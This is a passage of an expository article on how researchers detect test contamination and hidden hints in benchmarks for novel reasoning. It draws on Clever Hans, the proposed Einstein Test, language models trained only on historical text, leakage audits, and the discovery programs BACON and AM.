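# Detecting hidden guidance and contamination in benchmarks for novel reasoning

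## What a test of novel reasoning assumes

A benchmark is a fixed set of problems with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Most benchmarks measure skill at a familiar kind of task. A smaller group tests whether a system can solve a problem without having seen the solution, or a closely related one, before. Researchers are interested in this ability partly for scientific reasons and partly because a system that has it might make discoveries of its own. But a high score is evidence of the ability only if the problems were new to the system and nobody accidentally pointed it towards the expected answer, conditions that are hard to meet and even harder to check.

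### How a language model learns and how testers examine it

Most of the systems tested are language models, which are programs that take a stretch of text and assign a probability to every possible next word or piece of a word. Their predictions depend on billions of adjustable numbers, called weights. In pre-training, developers run the program over a very large body of text, much of it from the web, and after each prediction they adjust the weights slightly to make the word that actually came next more probable. The weights come to encode whatever helps prediction, including grammar, facts, habits of argument and sometimes whole passages word for word. Developers usually announce a cut-off date, and the training data should contain no text written after it.

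After pre-training, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. In post-training, developers improve this by training the model on instructions paired with good responses, and then often by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a problem many times, a procedure gives each attempt a score called the reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. In mathematics or programming, the reward can come from an automatic check of the answer.

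A model's weights normally stay fixed during a test. The tester sends the model each question with some instructions, and may use a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and control code that let a model search the web or run programs. A grader then compares the model's answer with a reference answer. The grader may be a person, a few lines of code or a second language model, called a judge model. The score is usually the share of questions the model got right.

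In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) credits benchmarks with much of the field's progress, because everyone gets the same questions and anyone can rerun the test cheaply. This openness is also a weakness, because once people publish a fixed set of questions and discuss it online, it can end up in the training data of later models.

### New to whom?

Whether a problem is novel depends on what the solver has encountered before. A geometry puzzle may be new to a pupil but familiar to their teacher. When the solver is a machine, novelty also depends on what the people who built it had encountered.

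Chollet, then at Google, distinguishes two kinds of generalisation. System-centric generalisation is the ability to handle situations that the system itself has not encountered. An engineer measures this by training an image classifier on one set of photographs and testing it on another. Developer-aware generalisation is the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has encountered. The two differ whenever the developer puts knowledge in by hand. If an engineer studies a few hundred puzzles and writes fixed rules for solving them, every puzzle is new to the program, which has learned nothing from experience, but the engineer deserves the credit for its successes. Chollet notes that developer-aware generalisation is the same as system-centric generalisation if we count the developer as part of the system.

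Chollet's example is ANALOGY, a program that Evans wrote in the 1960s to solve geometric analogies like those in human intelligence tests. Later programmers did the same with other such tests. In Chollet's view, the programmers were the ones taking the test, because they had solved the abstract form of the problem themselves and written the solution as code. Designers of intelligence tests assume that people do not practise for them, but this is difficult to enforce for machines. More generally, he argues, experimenters can reach any level of skill at a known task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, which hides how well the system generalises. Adding more tasks does not solve this problem if the developers know the tasks in advance.

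Chollet therefore wants test tasks to be unknown to both the system and its developers. His puzzle benchmark, ARC-AGI, follows that rule, but Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) concede in *ARC Prize 2025* that a model can overfit even to secret puzzles if the public ones closely resemble them.

The standard fits language models slightly awkwardly. Developers have read only a tiny fraction of the pre-training text, so they can train a model on a solution they have never seen. They may also have a good idea of what kind of question to expect without having seen the question itself. Novelty also comes in degrees. Chollet's scale runs from local generalisation (new photographs of cats and dogs, after many labelled ones) through broad generalisation (a whole category of tasks, including situations the creators could not foresee) to extreme generalisation, where new tasks share only abstract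 features with old ones. Tests of novel reasoning aim at the upper part of that scale. A leak moves a problem down the scale, and this can't be detected from the score alone.

### Leaked answers and leaked hints

Contamination occurs when test questions, their answers or close copies of them reach a system before or during the test. A close copy is a paraphrase, a translation or an equivalent problem with the same solution but different wording. Hidden guidance is an unintended hint that steers a system towards the expected answer. The hint can be in the data, the training, the wording of the problem or people's help.

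Contamination is like finding the code to a four-digit combination lock written on a note. Guidance is like hearing that the owner likes to use years from the 1900s, which reduces the possible codes from 10,000 to 100. The person who hears this still has to work through them, so an onlooker sees honest effort. Guidance is harder to find in a model's output for the same reason, because the output shows reasoning and some of it is the model's own.

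Leaks can enter at five stages of building and testing a model. First, developers select the data, and they may include a text that contains the answer or may favour papers that later turned out to matter. Second, they choose a curriculum (the order and mix of the training material) and a reward, and if they know the target, they may set practice problems that lead up to it. Third, somebody words the problem and decides which facts to mention. Fourth, during the test, a model with web access may look up the answer, or a human helper may reveal it. Finally, a grader who knows the expected answer can read it into a vague one.

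Scoring errors can also lower a model's score. According to The News International's *Is AI ready to rewrite our understanding of physics?* (2026), researchers at Yale and elsewhere re-graded six widely used physics tests in 2026. Of the 250 answers they reviewed that had been marked wrong, only 12 were real physics errors by the model. Leading models had scored as low as 30%, and their scores rose to as high as 94% after the researchers fixed the flawed questions. Before attributing a change in score to a leak, an auditor has to rule out a bad answer key.

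For contamination, the effect on a score is simple arithmetic. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy, *f* the fraction of questions that leaked and *b* its accuracy on those. Then

reported score = (1 − *f*) × *a* + *f* × *b*

Suppose a model would get 40% of the questions right unaided, but a fifth of the questions have leaked and it answers 95% of those correctly. The clean questions contribute 0.8 × 40 = 32 points and the leaked ones 0.2 × 95 = 19, so the reported score is 51%. Another model with a true accuracy of 45% and no leaks would appear weaker.

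The inflation is *f* × (*b* − *a*), here 0.2 × 55 = 11 points, so the same leak inflates scores more when true accuracy is lower. It adds one point at a true accuracy of 90%, but 18 points at 5%, which raises the measured score to 23%, more than four times the true accuracy. Scores on benchmarks for novel reasoning tend to start near that low end.

An auditor can solve the formula for *a*, but needs good values for *f* and *b*. If the auditor in the example finds only half of the leaked questions, the corrected figure comes out at about 46% instead of 40%. The calculation also assumes that the leaked questions were no easier than the rest. Hidden guidance is even harder to correct for, because a hint in the instructions or the training may affect every question, leaving no unaffected ones to compare with. The only remedy is to remove the hint and run the test again.

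### Clever Hans

Psychologists worked out how to detect hidden guidance in 1904 by studying a horse named Hans. His owner, Wilhelm von Osten of Berlin, had taught him to answer questions by tapping a hoof, and sincerely believed that he could read, count, calculate and tell musical notes apart. A group that included the psychologist Carl Stumpf looked for the usual tricks of animal trainers and found none. Observers proposed explanations ranging from smell to thought-waves.

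In *Clever Hans*, Pfungst describes how he and his colleagues settled the matter by alternating two kinds of trial in a canvas tent in von Osten's courtyard. In one kind the questioner knew the answer, and in the other, which Pfungst called "procedure without knowledge", nobody present did. Because the trials alternated, fatigue or a bad mood could not explain the failures. For numerals, the experimenters held up cards that only the horse could see. For sums, von Osten whispered one number in the horse's ear and Pfungst whispered another, so only Hans heard both.

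| Task | Questioner knew the answer | Questioner did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Reading numerals | 98% of 42 trials correct | 8% of 49 |
| Finding a written word among placards | 14 of 14 | 0 of 12 |
| Adding two whispered numbers | 29 of 31 | 3 of 31 |

Across all the series, Hans was right 90 to 100% of the time when the questioner knew the answer and at most 10% of the time when the questioner did not, so he was getting the answers from people. To find out how, Pfungst planned to block one sense at a time, beginning with sight. With large blinders on, Hans answered 6% of 35 questions correctly when he certainly could not see the questioner, and 89% of 56 when he could. Pfungst did not need to test the other senses, because he had meanwhile spotted the signal. After asking a question, people bent forward slightly to watch the hoof. When the count reached the right number, they jerked their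 heads up very slightly, and Hans stopped. Colleagues who watched Pfungst himself found his movements "minimal, and often quite imperceptible". As a last check, Pfungst showed that he could make Hans fail by suppressing the movements and get any answer he liked by making them on purpose.

This is the basic audit for hidden guidance, in which the tester cuts one channel, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the score falls. AI researchers call it an ablation when they remove one ingredient of the data, the training or the prompt. Pfungst's report also shows how such audits can go wrong.

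A test can mislead if it only partly blocks a channel for hidden cues. Before the large blinders, von Osten had supplied small ones, and in 39 of 108 trials nobody could tell whether Hans had seen around the edge. Hans got 72% of those doubtful trials right. Von Osten counted them as trials without sight, which brings the success rate "without sight" to about half and makes it look as if Hans didn't rely on visual cues. A test can also mislead if it leaves open a channel that nobody has thought of. In a test of the calendar, Hans named the weekday correctly for 4 of 14 dates, and his keeper, who was standing nearby, turned out to know the answers for those four.

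The third is an auditor who knows which result to expect. Von Osten wrongly thought that Hans heard his inner speech, and he ran an ablation to prove it. With the horse's ears supposedly blocked, 95% of 20 answers were wrong, and with the sound supposedly getting through, all 28 were right. But when Pfungst repeated the trials, Hans gave correct answers with his ears blocked, and did just as well when Pfungst had not asked the question, even silently. Von Osten's expectations had apparently shaped his own head movements, and his test had not stopped Hans from seeing them.

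### The Einstein Test

The most ambitious proposal for a test of novel reasoning is *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026), a two-page opinion article in the May issue of *Communications of the ACM*. It proposes a rediscovery test, in which a system has to repeat a past breakthrough it knows nothing about. This would put people in much the same position as von Osten.

1. The developers submit the system's architecture, specification and training procedures to a testing team.
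2. A committee of experts then picks a historical breakthrough and assembles a dataset of everything known up to that point, with all later knowledge removed. The system may train on this dataset and return to it during the test. The testers check that it has had no other source.
3. The testing team tells the system which unsolved problems faced the scientists of the time.
4. Experts act as the system's research assistants. If it asks for experimental data that existed then, or that the methods of the period could have produced, they supply the data. If the experiment was not feasible, they say so, and the system may propose an approach of its own, which the experts have to see carried out.
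5. The run ends when the system announces that it has succeeded, asserts a wrong answer or gives up. The experts verify the result and compare it with the historical one. To pass, the system must produce a solution formally equivalent to the original discovery, or one that goes beyond it.

The order of the first two steps helps meet Chollet's condition, since developers who do not know which breakthrough the committee will choose cannot easily build towards it. But it only partly meets the condition, because there are few breakthroughs on this scale and every developer knows what they are.

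According to the article, the guidance in step three must not bring in an inadvertent "guiding hand", for instance by stressing facts that look crucial in hindsight but had no evident connection with the problem at the time. In *LLMs can’t jump*, a position paper from Google DeepMind, Zahavy (2026) argues that language models cannot form the premises of a theory such as general relativity, but grants that one could plausibly do the deductive work if given Einstein's assumptions. On that view, a hint that reveals the assumptions gives away the part of the problem the test is meant to measure.

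The article's example of special relativity shows how easily this happens. Benrimoh and colleagues suggest challenging the system to explain time dilation, or the behaviour of light and electromagnetic waves. Before 1905, physicists were trying to explain the behaviour of light, but not time dilation, the slowing of moving clocks. Joseph Larmor had found something like it in his equations for orbiting electrons, but Einstein derived it from his theory as a general fact about time. Instructions that mention time dilation would therefore reveal something about the answer.

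The resemblance to von Osten is closest in step four, where the assistants know the discovery and decide whether a request is feasible, how to phrase a refusal and which of several datasets fits an imprecise question. Pfungst's remedy would be to use assistants who do not know the answer, but any expert in the physics of 1905 has almost certainly heard of relativity. A catalogue of experimental results, fixed before the run starts, might partly solve this problem.

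Benrimoh and colleagues deliberately leave the technical details to historians of science, AI experts and leading figures in each field. These details include limits on time and computing resources, how to choose the experts and the breakthroughs, how to curate the data, how to decide whether an answer matches the historical one, and how many challenges a system must pass. They acknowledge that keeping later knowledge out of the dataset would be a significant challenge. They also warn about a guiding hand but give no procedure for detecting one. This omission matters more than it would in an ordinary benchmark because each challenge in the Einstein Test is a single problem with a yes-or-no result, so one good hint could decide it. In a benchmark of 500 questions, one leaked question changes the score by at most 0.2 percentage points.

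Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, described a version of the same idea at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported that he would train a system only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Several teams have since built models whose training data stops at a past date, according to *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (张, 2026) in China's *Science and Technology Daily*. The choice of year is a form of guidance, because by 1911 Einstein had already published the idea that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable and had used it to predict that the sun bends starlight. Training data that ends in that year therefore includes the start of his own route to the theory.

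## Keeping later knowledge out of models trained to a past date

A rediscovery test needs a solver that has never read about the discovery. The most direct way to get one is to train a model only on text written before a chosen year. This is expensive, but Göttlich, Loibner and Voth argue in *History LLMs* that cheaper methods are inadequate, because a model trained on modern text stores knowledge of later events in its weights and prompting cannot fully remove it. They compare such a model to a historian of the 1938 Munich Agreement, who cannot forget the war that followed.

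### Three models of the past

Göttlich and colleagues pre-trained and fine-tuned Ranke-4B, a family of models with 4 billion weights each, only on text from before a fixed date. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) puts Ranke-4B's training text at 80 billion tokens (words or pieces of words).

Luo and colleagues trained their model, TypewriterLM, on English text dated 1700 to 1913. Nearly 98% of the text comes from scanned Harvard Library books. The rest includes British Library books, parliamentary debates, Royal Society papers and trial records from the Old Bailey. The team dropped badly scanned books and then removed traces of modern handling, such as library stamps, donor notes, catalogue numbers and web addresses.

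The largest of the three is talkie, which Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026, *Introducing talkie*) trained on English-language books, newspapers, periodicals, scientific journals, patents and case law. They chose the end of 1930 as the cutoff because US copyright has expired on works up to then, not because of any particular discovery. To catch misdated documents, they built a classifier that checks short sequences of words for signs of later writing, and used it to filter out whole documents.

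| Model | Weights | Training text | Cut-off date | Later knowledge found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranke-4B | 4 billion | 80 billion tokens | 1913 to 1946, depending on version | No measurement in *History LLMs* |
| TypewriterLM | 7.24 billion | 54 billion tokens | 1913 | Founding of Czechoslovakia (1918) and of the International Labour Organization (1919); US Civil Rights Act (1964) in a first version |
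| talkie | 13 billion | 260 billion tokens | 1930 | Some details of the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany; the New Deal in an earlier version |

Levine and colleagues call models of this kind contamination-free by construction. That is close to true for modern test questions such as programming exercises, but later facts clearly got through. When a user asked talkie who was US president in 1936, it named Franklin D. Roosevelt and listed New Deal laws. (The report credits this answer to the finished model in one place and to an earlier version with 7 billion weights in another.)

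### How later text gets past a date filter

Luo and colleagues traced two of their leaks to the library catalogue. The catalogue's main date for a book is the year of printing, but for a journal or other serial it can be the year the series began. *Mineral Resources of the United States* began in 1882, so a volume describing the new Czecho-Slovak republic was treated as a pre-1913 text. The Civil Rights Act got in through the journal of the House of Representatives, which began in 1789. This error is a particular problem for a rediscovery test, because scientists usually publish discoveries in serials.

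Kocur (2026), in *Wieszcz-XIX*, also found catalogue dates unreliable for a collection of Polish texts from 1800 to 1918. Kocur checked 3,978 documents from outside the Polish digital libraries and picked out 13 scans from collections that hold modern editions and 27 uploads with no statement of rights. Checking the date field had caught none of these 40 documents.

Some collections have no dates. In *Lüshi-1840*, Liu (2026) set out to train a model on Chinese text composed before 1840, but the open collections give a dynasty at best. Liu first assigned each book to the first dynasty named in its opening lines. This put the collected works of Liang Qichao, who died in 1929, in the Liang dynasty of 502–557. When prompted with the Qing reign names up to the one current in 1840, the resulting model added the next one, which began in 1851. The method also left out most of the text from the Qing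 period, which began in 1644 and covers the last two centuries before the cut-off, so only about 1.5% of the collection came from that period.

Old texts may also contain modern additions. Liu selected books by date of composition, regardless of when the edition was published. Even after a much more careful second attempt, Liu found a medical classic with 2,741 notes by its 1924 editor. Selecting by printing date avoids such notes but loses old texts that survive only in later editions. Translations cause a similar problem. One of Kocur's sources classifies works by the period of the original, which let in 11 volumes of Proust in a Polish translation from the late 1930s.

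Scanning can add text that was not in the original document. Luo and colleagues mention an earlier model of Victorian London that sometimes produced the words "Digitized by Google". Newer transcription software, which uses language models to read the page, makes fewer mistakes, but Levine and colleagues found that it may make up modern facts. They are building their own transcription system for historical text.

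A subtler leak can come from the tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens for the model. The usual method starts from single characters or bytes, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this until the vocabulary is full. Frequent words end up as single tokens, while rare words stay in pieces. A tokenizer built on modern text might therefore have one token for "spacetime", even if the model's training text ends in 1900. To avoid this, Gebhart and Funk (2026), in *SciTBERT*, trained a separate tokenizer for each yearly cut-off from 2013 to 2025, and Luo and colleagues also built theirs from historical text. The leak is probably small, because a token that never occurs in training acquires almost no meaning, but preventing it takes little work.

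Gebhart and Funk also guard against hindsight in citations. Some models learn to place a scientific paper close to the papers it cites and those that cite it. Citations from later years show which papers turned out to matter, so Gebhart and Funk keep a citation link only if both documents existed by the cut-off date.

### Searching for anachronisms

The simplest audit is a search for words that nobody used before the cutoff date. Making Kocur's search work required reading many passages by hand to find false alarms. "Stalin" was a surname in the press of 1914, and activists of 1905–07 had already used the phrase "Polish People's Republic". Years also caused false alarms, because a loan from 1908 ran until 1968 and the scanning software had misread 1289 as 1989. Kocur's final rule excludes any document with a strong marker such as "gestapo", and counts weaker markers only if the spelling also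 looks modern. Together with checks on provenance and duplicates, it removed 2.47% of the text and reduced the number of documents containing "hitler" from 331 to zero.

A count of zero is weak evidence that the text is clean, as Liu points out, because the cleaning rules delete text containing the same words that the audit counts. Liu therefore searched again with markers the rules had not used, and found at least four whole books from after 1840 and editors' closing notes from as late as 1928. An auditor would do well to keep some markers out of the cleaning rules from the start.

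Even a good list of words misses later text that avoids them. Kocur found a pamphlet on negotiations in the spring of 1920 only by reading documents that had fallen just short of the threshold for exclusion. This is a serious gap for a physics test, because a popular account of relativity can explain the theory with ordinary words such as "clock", "train" and "light".

### Questioning the model

An auditor without access to the training text can only examine the model. Outsiders are currently in this position with talkie. According to Willison's *Introducing talkie* (2026), Levine said in April that the team would do its best to share the data, or at least the scripts to reproduce it.

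One way to test for later knowledge is to ask a model about events after its cutoff date. Luo and colleagues took events from Wikipedia's timelines for 1700 to 2025 and kept 1,744 that a modern model could date and describe. They gave each historical model a short description of the event and asked for the year and an explanation, and a judge model graded the answers. The strict rule required the right year and a correct detail that was not in the question, while the relaxed rule required only the detail.

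For events after the cut-off date, the leakier chat version of TypewriterLM scored 0.1% under the strict rule and 0.6% under the relaxed one, and the chat version of talkie scored 0.0% and 0.9%. But even under the relaxed rule, TypewriterLM recalled only 20.3% of events from before its cut-off date, and talkie 53.3%. If a model recalls leaked events as readily as legitimate ones, the share of later events that leaked into its training text is roughly its recall rate for later events divided by its rate for earlier ones, or 3% for TypewriterLM and 1.7% for talkie. The true share could be higher, because a leaked event may appear on only a page or two, or lower, because some correct answers are lucky guesses. Talkie's strict score of 0.0% is particularly uninformative, since Levine and colleagues had already found knowledge of the United Nations in the model.

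The second approach measures how well the model predicts descriptions of events, so it needs no answers from the model. If the model gives a token the probability *p*, the token's surprise is −log₂ *p* bits, so a token with probability 1/2 contributes 1 bit and one with probability 1/1,024 contributes 10. The auditor adds up the bits for a description and divides by its length in bytes. In Luo and colleagues' tests, the average for the base version of TypewriterLM (before instruction tuning) rose from 1.24 bits per byte for events before its cut-off date to 1.60 for later ones, and the average for talkie rose from 1.14 to 1.61. The average for a model trained on modern text stayed roughly flat over the same years.

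This is good evidence of a cut-off on average, but Liu's results show that it is a poor guide to individual leaks. Liu used a history of the Qing dynasty compiled in 1914–27 and measured surprise relative to a modern model. For Lüshi-1840, relative surprise was 1.38 times as high for events after 1840 as for events up to 1820, while for modern models the ratio was about 1.00. Yet none of Liu's tests of the model revealed the late books and notes that the word search had found. The rise was also gradual and began well before the intended cut-off, with relative surprise going from 0.88 for events of the 1770s to 1.04 for the 1820s and 1.20 for the 1840s. Most of the Qing material in the training text was court chronicles, which ended in 1820 because officials did not compile the next set until 1856. Surprise therefore depends on how well the training text covers a period, and a rise does not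 prove that the model has not read about the events. Another model still showed a ratio of 1.09, although its training collection included the history used in the test.

Comparing a historical model with a modern twin helps distinguish ignorance of later events from general weakness. Levine and colleagues trained a second model with the same architecture and amount of computation as talkie, but on modern web text. talkie did worse on tests of knowledge, and removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 roughly halved the gap. They suspect that scanning errors and differences in subject matter explain some of the rest. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) uses questions written from texts of 1831–1930. On those about knowledge and inference, talkie did better than its twin, preferring the right answer 44% of the time against 34%. This comparison cannot reveal a leak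 by itself, because the two models differ in much more than the dates of their training text.

### The no-training-leakage condition

Economists face the same problem when they test whether a model can forecast share prices, because the model may already have read what happened. In *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models*, He, Lv and colleagues (2025) built a series of models with yearly cut-off dates from 1999 to 2024. They call them chronologically consistent, meaning that each should contain only what people could have known by its date. Their formal standard comes from the economists Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Ashesh Rambachan.

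Take any text *r*. Let *q*(T) be the probability that *r* was in the training data, and *q*(T | D) the same probability given that *r* is in the test. There is no training leakage if

*q*(T | D) / *q*(T) = 1 for every *r*.

For the measured error to equal the true error, texts in the test must be as likely as any others to have been in the training data. Suppose that 10% of all texts were in the training data, but 50% of the test texts were. The ratio of the test share to the overall share is 5, and the model's error on the test will usually be lower than on fresh material. He et al. write the measured error as the true error minus a leakage term, which has the ratio minus 1 as a factor and so is zero when the two shares are equal.

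The condition has to cover both pre-training and instruction tuning because a model can learn a fact in either. He et al. give each text one indicator per stage, equal to 1 if the text was in that stage's data and 0 if not. The overall indicator is the larger of the two. If a text containing the answer is absent from pre-training but used in instruction tuning, its indicators are 0 and 1, so the overall indicator is 1 and the text counts as training data. Keeping later text out of both stages makes both indicators 0, which satisfies the condition.

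He and colleagues excluded pre-training documents published after the cut-off. Finding suitable tuning data was harder, because most collections of instructions and answers are recent. They had GPT-4.1 screen public collections for any sign of knowledge from after 1999, and kept over 425,000 examples that it passed with full confidence. This screen is looser than the formula, which goes by the date of the text. People and language models wrote the examples in the 2020s, and only the content had to be free of later knowledge. The formula is also too narrow for a rediscovery test, because it tracks whether the model has seen a particular text, and a discovery can leak through any footnote or exam question that mentions it.

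To check the result, He and colleagues had each model complete a list of US presidents. No model gave the right name for an election after its cut-off date. But every version from 2015 to 2024 also got the 2008 election wrong, answering "George W." instead of Barack Obama, so a wrong answer does not show that the training text lacked the right one.

Post-training is also a weak point for the historical models. Levine and colleagues took their first set of instructions and answers from sources such as etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias. They then used a modern model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, as a judge in further training, and finished with conversations between talkie and Claude Opus 4.6. They acknowledge that this shapes talkie's behaviour anachronistically, and an earlier version answered in listicles after reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues were stricter, requiring every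 word in a training answer, apart from a short list of function words, to come from the historical passage it was based on. However, a modern model still wrote the first 1,000 instructions, which people then reviewed.

### Telling a modern model to ignore what it knows

This work would be unnecessary if a modern model could ignore its later knowledge on request. Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026), in *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, measured how well three models do this on 2,769 yes-or-no forecasting questions. The outcomes of 1,942 questions were known before the models' cut-off dates, so the models could have learned them in training. The other 827, whose outcomes came later, served as a control group.

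Zhang and colleagues split each model's written reasoning into individual claims and checked whether anyone could have known each claim at the date in the question. They also estimated how much each claim affected the forecast by rerunning the model with different subsets of the claims and averaging the change each claim made (its Shapley value). The leakage rate is the share of the total influence that came from claims nobody could have known yet.

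| Leakage rate | Qwen3.5-35B | Kimi-K2.5 | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction only, outcome possibly in the weights | 5.2% | 2.7% | 1.0% |
| Instruction only, control group | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search, outcome possibly in the weights | 13.1% | 8.9% | 4.7% |
| Instruction and date-filtered search, control group | 16.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |

The instruction did not keep out all later knowledge, since leakage was five to nine times as high when the models could have known the outcome. Giving them a search engine limited to earlier pages increased leakage, because web pages carry wrong dates and people edit them after publication. Checking each claim, with a second attempt after any violation, cut the rates with search to between 0.8% and 1.8% on questions whose outcomes could be in the weights.

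Leakage rates of a few per cent may be tolerable in a large set of forecasts, but one remembered idea can decide the result of a rediscovery test. The method also checks only what the model writes, so a model that remembers the answer could build a plausible argument for it from old facts, and every claim would pass.

The wording of the instruction also matters. Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*, found that models leaked less when told to use only information from before a date than when asked to imagine that it was that date. Putting the instruction before the question also worked better than putting it after. A model that could reliably separate earlier from later knowledge should not be so sensitive to phrasing. Ding and colleagues then trained two small models to criticise answers that used later knowledge, which cut average leakage by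 42 and 38 percentage points. Leakage must have been at least that high before, far above the rates in the table, although they count leaked answers and claims without weighing their influence.

### Deleting a discovery from a trained model

Unlearning goes further than an instruction because it changes the model's weights. Developers briefly train a finished model further so that it stops producing a chosen piece of knowledge but keeps its other abilities. *Unlearning-as-Ablation*, a 2025 proposal, would remove a known result this way, along with the supporting steps and paraphrases that give it away, then test whether the model can derive it again. This approach is attractive because testers could use a strong modern model.

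The hard part is deciding what to delete. Relativity appears in modern text under its own name, but also in accounts of satellite navigation and particle accelerators and in the notation of later physics. The tester has to remove these hints without depriving the model of the electrodynamics that Einstein started from.

It is also hard to tell whether the deletion worked. A model that fails every question about relativity may have lost the knowledge, or it may only have stopped expressing it, and a little further training could bring it back. An auditor can search a collection of documents for a leak but has no comparable way to search billions of weights. Success after unlearning would therefore be weaker evidence of novel reasoning than success by a model that had never read about the discovery.

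### What a failure is worth

Stricter filters make a success more convincing, but they can remove what the solver needs. The screening instruction used by He and colleagues rejects any subject that became important only after 1999, "even if it existed before that date". In a rediscovery test, that rule would remove the neglected early work that the discovery depended on. Kocur's cleaning dropped lines with too few ordinary words, and those lines held 52% of all the digits in the text. This does little harm to a model of Polish prose, but a model used for physics would lack the tables of measurements.

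The language of the training text also limits what a model can learn. Both talkie and TypewriterLM learned almost entirely from English, while much of the physics that led to relativity appeared in German and French. Royal Society papers make up only 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training text.

The text left after removing later knowledge produces a weak model. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learns 30% as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions of the same texts, and that simple cleaning raises this to about 70%. On a multiple-choice science test for schoolchildren, where guessing gives about 25%, TypewriterLM scored 27.9% and a modern model with fewer weights scored 51.6%. Some of the difference comes from unfamiliar language. When Luo and colleagues rewrote another test in the prose of around 1800, TypewriterLM's score rose from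 36% to 40% and the modern model's fell from 66% to 54%. Even so, a model at this level is very unlikely to discover relativity, with or without the right documents.

Luo and colleagues name the Einstein Test as one use for leak-free models, but at present a failure would be better evidence of the model's general weakness than of language models' inability to make discoveries. In a programming experiment by Levine and colleagues, models trained on text from before 1931 were shown a few Python functions and then given 100 attempts at each new exercise. Every correct solution was either a one-line program or a small change to one of the examples. The best one reversed a cipher by changing a plus sign to a minus. Small tests of this kind could serve as a control. If a model can't make a small change to an example it has been shown, its failure to make a discovery is no evidence that language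 models in general can't make it.

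## Hints in the choice of facts and the wording of the problem

Even if a model has never read about a discovery, the person who sets the problem can give away most of the answer through the choice of facts. Someone who knows the solution tends to select the facts that turned out to matter. The Einstein Test article warns against this "guiding hand". Researchers were already arguing about it in the 1980s, over two programs that seemed to repeat great discoveries.

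### BACON and Kepler's third law

BACON is a series of programs that Pat Langley, Herbert Simon and colleagues wrote from 1978 onwards to find laws in tables of numbers. Its best-known success is rediscovering Kepler's third law, which Kepler published in 1619. If *D* is a planet's average distance from the Sun and *P* is the time it takes to orbit it, *D*³/*P*² is the same for every planet.

The program needs only a few rules to reach this result. It divides one quantity by another if they rise together, and multiplies them if one rises while the other falls. Each result becomes a new column in the table, and when a column is constant within a set tolerance, the program reports a law.

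Heeffer's *Models of Scientific Discovery* reproduces the table that the team gave to the third version, BACON.3. The table puts Mars at 1.524 times the Earth's distance from the Sun and Jupiter at 5.199 times. It also gives each planet a "slope", apparently its motion in degrees per day, of 0.524 for Mars and 0.083 for Jupiter. Dividing 360 degrees by these slopes gives orbits of 687 and 4,337 days, or 1.881 and 11.875 years.

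| Quantity | Mars | Jupiter | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| *D* | 1.524 | 5.199 | |
| *P* | 1.881 | 11.875 | *D* and *P* rise together, so divide |
| *D*/*P* | 0.810 | 0.438 | Falls as *D* rises, so multiply by *D* |
| *D*²/*P* | 1.235 | 2.276 | Rises as *D*/*P* falls, so multiply the two |
| *D*³/*P*² | 1.000 | 0.997 | Constant, so report a law |

The arithmetic is short because people had already made several decisions. They picked two variables, although an astronomer in 1600 might also have considered a planet's brightness or the tilt of its orbit. They measured distance from the Sun, which makes sense only to someone who accepts Copernicus. The choice of units matters less, since *D*³/*P*² would also be constant in miles and days, though it would not equal 1.

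They also supplied clean data. BACON.1, the first version, worked on three imaginary planets with distances of 1, 4 and 9 and periods of 1, 8 and 27. The team admitted that these numbers "were contrived to fit Kepler's law exactly". Kepler and his contemporaries had only approximate measurements.

Heeffer's other example, the law of refraction, shows how much the choice of variable can reveal about the answer. When light passes from air into water, it bends, and the sine of the angle at which it arrives is a fixed multiple of the sine of the angle at which it continues. Ptolemy tabulated the angles around AD 160, and Kepler missed the law even though he worked from a very similar table. BACON.4 received a table of sines. The team wrote in a note that they "simply told the system to examine the sines", and that the next version would arrive at the sine by itself. But that version received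 the lengths of two sides of a right-angled triangle, whose ratio is the sine. Some of the "sines" in the BACON.4 table are greater than 1, which is impossible for a real angle, so somebody must have calculated them from the law.

Ptolemy's own figures would have led the program to a different law. Heeffer found that they fit a simple quadratic formula exactly. If *n* is the angle of arrival in tens of degrees, the angle in water is (33*n* − *n*²)/4 degrees. At 80 degrees this gives 50, whereas the sine law gives about 48. Heeffer explains the fit by saying that Ptolemy filled in the table using a Babylonian method, in which each step is smaller than the last by a fixed amount. A person who corrects such a table before giving it to a program must already know the right law.

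Chalmers, French and Hofstadter (1992) turned this into a general criticism of artificial intelligence research. They argued that deciding which features of a situation matter and how to describe them is part of a scientist's thinking and cannot be separated from the rest of it, even in principle. They therefore rejected the defence that a future "representation module" could prepare the table and a program like BACON could do the rest.

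Langley, one of BACON's creators, wrote in *Rediscovering Physics with BACON.3* that the program could "discover and ignore irrelevant variables", so it did not depend entirely on a perfect selection of variables. The team also claimed to model only a small part of a scientist's work, guessing that finding laws in data takes up 1 to 10% of a scientist's time.

Their best evidence came from *Laboratory Replication of Scientific Discovery Processes*, in which Qin and Simon gave 14 people the planets' distances and periods without saying what the numbers were. Four found Kepler's law and a fifth came very close, using methods similar to BACON's. Most people failed even with the right two columns, so finding the formula is a real problem. But since four succeeded, the two columns must contain a large part of Kepler's work. BACON shows that a few simple rules can find a formula once somebody has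 chosen the variables, which is much less than making the discovery.

### AM and the language it was written in

Douglas Lenat wrote AM (Automated Mathematician) for his doctoral thesis in the 1970s. It started from elementary concepts such as sets and lists, and used a large collection of rules of thumb to invent new concepts and judge which were interesting. Nobody gave it a theorem to aim for, but it arrived at the natural numbers, multiplication, prime numbers, and the conjecture that every number breaks down into primes in only one way.

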